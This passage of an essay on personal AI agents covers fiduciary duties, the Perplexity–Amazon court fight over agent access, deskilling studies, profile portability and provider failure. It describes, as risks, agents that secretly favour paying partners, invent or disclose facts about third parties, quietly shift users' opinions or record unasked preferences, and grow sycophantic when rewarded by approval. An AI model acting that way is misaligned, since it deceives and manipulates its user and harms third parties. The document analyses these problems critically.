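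The main objection is that a company can't be loyal to its users while it also owes loyalty to shareholders who profit from exploiting them. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) summarises the debate, which began with proposals to make online platforms into fiduciaries. Khan and Pozen raised the objection in 2019, and feared that calling platforms fiduciaries would do little except delay stronger regulation of how those companies are built and make money. Tuch replied in 2021 that fiduciary law often governs people with duties to more than one party, and that the objection confuses what a company owes with what its managers owe.

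Tuch seems right that such a duty is possible, since clients can sue law firms and asset managers for disloyalty even though those firms have owners who want profits. Tuch's reply is less reassuring about whether the duty would work. A model that slightly favours partners leaves no document to show a court, as a secret commission might, and a user who lost 30p has little reason to sue. Regulators would need matched tests like those Liu and Li and colleagues have built, in which only the maker's commission changes. Banning commissions on users' purchases outright, as well as imposing the duty, would be a practical answer to Khan and Pozen's fear, because a ban is easier to check than loyalty.

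The duty of loyalty also doesn't settle whether the agent should follow Ana's stated wish or do what it thinks is good for her when the two conflict. A duty to act for her benefit could seem to justify overruling her. The duty of obedience limits this, since an agent may not exceed its authority however good its intentions. Together the two duties describe something close to a delegate that asks questions and gives honest advice.

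Riedl and Desai would have AI agents put the user first unless that means breaking the law, but an agent can obey the law and still treat other people unfairly. An agent that puts Ana first might exaggerate her father's disability to sway the council, or reveal his diagnosis to help her case. Lawyers' professional rules protect courts and third parties as well as clients. AI agents in public consultations would need similar rules, such as one against inventing facts on a user's behalf.

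### Can a website refuse the user's agent?

Ana can choose a loyal agent only if the websites she uses let it in. Kapoor and colleagues want rules that stop platforms from shutting out other companies' agents, and an American lawsuit is testing part of the question of whether platforms may do this. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose agent can shop on Amazon for its user, and Amazon wants to block that agent. Their public dispute began in November 2025, according to Campbell (2026) in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

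A court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon in March 2026, and a federal appeals court lifted the ban in August (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026). The appeals judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In their view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

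Amazon called the agent "uniquely reckless" and asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The ruling concerns only the temporary ban. The lawsuit was still going on when the court lifted the ban, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026), so Amazon could still win on other grounds.

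The ruling helps users, but only to a limited extent. If Amazon could exclude every outside agent, its customers might have to rely on one controlled by Amazon, which has a seller's incentives. But a website that admits an outside agent can still steer it, and CAVEAT suggests that a marketplace can do this without stating anything false. Platforms also have legitimate reasons for caution, because an agent that misuses a customer's account creates problems for both the customer and the seller.

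The court's reasoning is slightly at odds with the case for fiduciary duties. If Ana herself is the one using the website, her agent looks like a tool, like a browser, whereas advocates of fiduciary duties see it as a representative whose maker owes her duties. Both views can hold, since a ruling about who accesses a server under hacking laws needn't decide who is responsible when the agent picks the wrong taxi. But a maker that tells one court its product is the user's tool may find it convenient to say the same in another court when a user complains about what the agent did.

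## Does relying on the agent weaken the user?

Even a loyal and accurate agent could harm Ana if she becomes unable to manage without it. Suppose it has spent three years writing her letters, comparing her options and speaking for her in consultations. She may have lost the skill to do these things herself, or come to hold the opinions it predicted for her. Even if she has kept her skills and opinions, she may find it too much trouble to switch to another agent. These problems need different remedies. Practice would restore her skill but wouldn't help her move her profile to another agent, and even a perfect transfer would carry over any opinions the first agent had given her.

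### What can people do once the AI is gone?

People keep a skill by using it. If Ana reads the Mill Street plan herself, she may notice that it doesn't mention drop-offs, and she'll be quicker to spot similar gaps in later plans. If the agent reads it for her, she gets the answer without the practice. She needs that practice partly to supervise the agent, because someone who can't read a plan critically can't judge a summary of it. A well-designed agent also handles the easy cases and asks her about the hard ones, so she would be out of practice when she had to decide the hard ones.

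Researchers study whether relying on AI weakens people by letting some people use it on a task and then testing everyone without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026) gave some participants a chatbot that already had the answers, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) had programmers learn an unfamiliar code library. Contractor and Reyes (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 2026) gave undergraduates 35 minutes to study a technical topic and write an essay on it. Fan (*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, 2026) reviews two earlier trials, one by Bastani and colleagues and one by Barcaui.

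The table compares the unaided scores of people who had used AI with those of people who hadn't. The figures in brackets give the differences in units of standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread.

| Experiment | People and task | When tested | Unaided score, AI group against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 585 adults, fractions | At once | 71% against 77% (−0.20) |
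| Liu and colleagues | 168 adults, reading | At once | 76% against 89% (−0.42) |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers, new library | At once | 50% against 67% (−0.74) |
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 school students, maths | Later exam | 17% lower with a plain chatbot, no detectable loss with one that gave hints |
| Barcaui | 120 undergraduates, coursework | After 45 days | 11 points lower |
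| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates, new topic | At once | 63.5% against 56.3% (+0.28) |
| Contractor and Reyes | The same students | After a week | 53.9% against 50.0% (+0.21) |

Most of these results count against AI, but they mainly show people learning less rather than losing a skill they already had. In the fractions experiment, the group without AI had just worked through eleven problems themselves. Ana already knows how to write a letter, so a closer comparison is a study of experienced endoscopists cited in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026). After months of working with AI, the doctors found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. The study was observational, though, so something else may have changed over those months.

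Liu and colleagues also found that people who had used AI gave up more easily. In the reading test, they skipped 8 percent of the questions, compared with 1 percent for the others. In the larger fractions experiment, they skipped 10 percent and the others 7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier version of that experiment had found bigger differences, but it excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying answers. When the researchers screened everyone beforehand instead, the gap in scores fell from 17 points to 6.

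How people use the AI seems to matter more than whether they have it. In the fractions experiment, those who said they mostly asked for answers went on to score 65 percent, while those who asked for hints scored 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their programmers and identified six ways of using the AI. Average scores were 65 to 86 percent for three of them, including asking for explanations, and 24 to 39 percent for the other three, including handing over the whole task. Only about 26 people had the AI, so each pattern describes a handful of them. Participants also chose how to use the AI, and keener learners may have chosen better ways. The trial by Bastani and colleagues is stronger evidence because chance decided who got the plain chatbot and who got the one that gave hints.

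Spending less time on the task may explain some of the harm. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, a 2026 study, the group with AI spent 5.9 minutes on one task, and the group without it spent 11.4. In the experiment where AI clearly helped, Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same amount of time. But Shen and Tamkin's programmers saved no significant time with AI and still learned less, so time can't be the whole explanation.

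The result closest to Ana's situation is how well the programming students remembered their own work. Right after the session, 85 percent of those without AI could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 48 percent of those with it. In a later test, 41 percent of the AI group couldn't recall any line. If a neighbour at a public meeting asked Ana to explain the entry her agent had submitted, she might have similar trouble.

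*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, a randomised experiment from 2026, also favours AI. Participants showed no harm after the AI was removed, and the less educated among them gained modestly, though the follow-up questions concerned the task they had just done. Together, the experiments support a fairly narrow worry that people who let AI do the work learn less from it, at least in the short run. It is still unknown whether years of using a personal agent would weaken an adult's existing judgement.

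### Which skills are worth keeping?

Some skills are safe to lose. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of navigating by the stars, which few people miss now that they have GPS. If Ana forgets how to find the right council form and spends the time she saves talking to the shopkeeper on Mill Street, she will probably understand the closure better. Most of the experiments can't test this argument, because they measure the skill people handed over and not what they did with the time they saved. Contractor and Reyes come closest to testing it. Their students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, and enjoyed the work more.

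People also rely on doctors and lawyers without learning medicine or law. That comparison works when Ana's agent explains how disabled parking permits work. It is weaker when the agent decides what she thinks of the closure, because no one else is an expert on that. Sharma and colleagues add that doctors have considerable power over what their patients know and can choose, which is why medicine has ethical training and rules about patients' autonomy. The fiduciary duties that some writers want for AI agents would serve a similar purpose. None of the experiments in the table compared AI with a human expert who did the work, so they can't show whether relying on AI weakens people more than relying on an expert does.

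The most thoroughly tested response is to build agents that teach users or hand work back to them. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, a chatbot that gave hints raised students' practice scores by 127 percent, compared with 48 percent for a plain one. Students who used the hint-giving chatbot showed no detectable loss on the exam. But withholding answers can discourage weaker learners, and people can open another chatbot.

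Maier and colleagues tried a gentler method with 704 people practising fractions. Their assistant gave general guidance by default and the full solution to anyone who asked for it. Between problems, some participants saw a message describing how much help they had been requesting and what that meant for their skill. The message roughly halved the odds that they asked for full solutions and raised their odds of a correct answer in the unaided test by 51 percent. Someone who would otherwise have got 60 percent right would get about 69 percent. Awarding points for working independently made no detectable difference.

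A personal agent could do something similar by telling Ana, "I've written your last twelve letters to the council. Would you like to draft this one?" Such offers add to her oversight burden, so she should choose which skills she wants to keep. Reading a plan critically and saying what she thinks of it are good candidates, but finding the right form is not.

### How a prediction becomes a preference

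An agent can also change what its user wants, or at least its record of what she wants. It predicts a choice and offers it to her. She accepts, perhaps because the choice is good enough and she is busy, and the agent treats her acceptance as evidence that the prediction was right. It then becomes more likely to predict similar choices.

Suppose Ana's agent is 60 percent sure that she wants Mill Street closed all week and not just at weekends, and it shows her a draft saying so. If the draft is right, she approves it 95 percent of the time. The agent assumes that if it is wrong, she approves it only 10 percent of the time. Once she clicks "approve", its confidence becomes

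0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10) ≈ 93 percent

But if Ana is tired and would let a wrong draft through 70 percent of the time, her approval should raise the agent's confidence only to 67 percent. At the earlier stakes of 10 for a right guess and −20 for a wrong one, asking her directly is worth about 10. The overconfident agent estimates that value at about 2, so it is more likely to skip the question, and it records "Ana supports full closure" in her profile.

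People seem to approve such drafts readily. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, a 2026 study of 1,501 British adults, participants gave their views on political proposals, and a model turned those views into a paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23 percent of the time, mostly in small ways. Many of the paragraphs may have been accurate already, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But an agent can't tell from the click alone whether a user approved a draft because it was accurate or because they didn't check it carefully. It also can't count on later corrections, which were rare on Habermolt.

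Careful approval only partly solves the problem. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people who wrote with an opinionated assistant and accepted only ideas they agreed with. But the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw, so they never considered the others. Ana could honestly agree with every sentence about safer walks to school and still submit something she wouldn't have written herself, because the agent never suggested a sentence about ambulances. If the agent also filtered what she reads, it would narrow both the ideas she comes across and the ones she is offered when she writes.

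Autocomplete suggestions can shift users' opinions as well as their text. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports on two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some had an autocomplete tool that the researchers had deliberately biased. Their views ended up almost half a point closer to the tool's position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of them called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a disclaimer didn't prevent the shift.

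The researchers measured opinions soon after the writing, so the shift may fade, and few real agents would push one side so hard. A personal agent's suggestions would also lean partly towards its user's past views. If those views dominate, the loop would keep Ana close to what she thought three years ago. If her profile contains little, the loop would move her towards the shared model's default, along with everyone else whose agent runs on that model. None of these experiments followed the whole loop, from prediction to approval to profile and back to prediction.

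The agent could weaken the loop by keeping better records. *Personal Intelligence* (Montes, 2026) proposes a profile in which every entry records its source, how certain it is and when it should expire. What the user declares outranks what the agent infers, and evidence that took the user some effort, such as a correction or a returned purchase, outranks a click. "Ana approved a draft supporting full closure" would therefore be a much weaker entry than "Ana wrote that she supports full closure". Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, has an even simpler safeguard: he writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. Ana could do the same by writing one sentence before she opens the agent's draft.

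### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, three of whom have ties to Anthropic or academic AI safety groups, looked for such problems in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that any of these holds:

- Her beliefs about reality are inaccurate. Ana might believe, wrongly, that ambulances can get past the bollards.
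- Her value judgements aren't really her own. She might let the agent decide whether her father's visits matter more than the children's safety.
- Her actions don't fit her values. Her entry in the consultation might support something she opposes.

One of their examples is very close to Ana's. Someone who values a forest is short of time and asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment misstates her position. She could still have written a faithful comment herself, so she has lost no skill. By the same definition, deferring to an AI is disempowering only when the result doesn't fit what the person knows and values.

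The study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment, as rated by a Claude model, because a person's true values are rarely clear from a transcript. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common, appearing in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Severe potential for distorted value judgements or distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 percent of those about society and culture, but in under 1 percent of those about software.

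Signs of actual harm were rarer. The model flagged evidence that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and that a user had taken an action at odds with their values in 0.018 percent. Some users had sent messages the AI drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell the chatbot. The undercount would be even larger for an agent that sends messages in the background. The study also analyzed each conversation separately, so it couldn't detect a slow change in one person over months.

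Training agents on user approval could reward them for disempowering users. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs-ups than average. But ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted against their values. People may enjoy handing over a decision and dislike it only once they see the consequences, so an agent that learns from ratings should ask for them later.

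### Moving to another agent

Ana might decide to leave her agent because it has become expensive or she no longer trusts its maker. Kapoor and colleagues expect switching to be hard because a new agent starts with no knowledge of its user. The obvious remedy is to let her take her profile to the new agent.

A useful profile contains more than the user's likes. In Montes's design, it also holds goals, constraints such as a budget or a need for step-free access, the context in which each preference applies, and the evidence for that preference. It records what the agent may do alone and what each outside service may see. If the user switches agents, a rule like "draft emails but don't send them" has to move with the rest of the profile, or the new agent might send emails without permission.

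Montes divides portability into three parts. Representation portability means that the new system can read the file, which requires a shared format like those for contacts and calendars. State portability means that copies on different devices can be merged, for instance when Ana's phone records that she supports the closure and her laptop records that she has changed her mind. Capability portability, which Montes considers the hardest part, means that Ana can still control what she shares after the move, for example by letting a shopping service see her budget but not her father's diagnosis. The paper is a proposal without experiments. Montes acknowledges that a common format would need competitors to cooperate and that a profile carried everywhere could be used to track its owner.

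Even a perfect copy of the file may not reproduce the old agent's behaviour, because that behaviour depended on more than the file. Another model may treat "Ana likes short answers" as a reason to drop every caveat. In Jain and colleagues' tests, stored profiles made some models much more sycophantic but had no clear effect on others. The new agent may also retrieve different memories for the same request, because vectors from one embedding model generally don't work with another, so it has to compute new ones from the text. If the old agent learned Ana's habits through fine-tuning, they are in its weights, not in the file. Even a new model trained on the complete log that Gwern proposes could behave differently.

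Before she cancels the old agent, Ana could test both agents on decisions she made without seeing a suggestion and that appear in neither the profile nor the log. If the old agent matches her choice in 42 of 50 cases and the new one in 30, the file hasn't carried over everything that mattered. She should also check a few permissions, such as whether the new agent leaves her emails as drafts.

### When the provider fails

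The company that runs Ana's agent might go bankrupt before she decides to leave. If nobody buys the company, the agent might shut down before she has exported her profile. If somebody does, the users' records may be one of the main things the buyer wants.

After a sale, Ana might keep her agent, but a company she never chose would have the agent's records, which could include her email, her finances and her father's health. The buyer could also change how the agent behaves, for example by adding commissions, without changing its name or manner.

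Keeping the profile on her own machine, as OpenClaw does, would protect Ana against a sudden shutdown. It would protect her less against a sale, because a company whose model runs in the cloud may still hold the requests her agent sent. Exporting a copy doesn't erase the original either. She would need a right to have the provider delete its copy before any sale, and enough notice to use that right.
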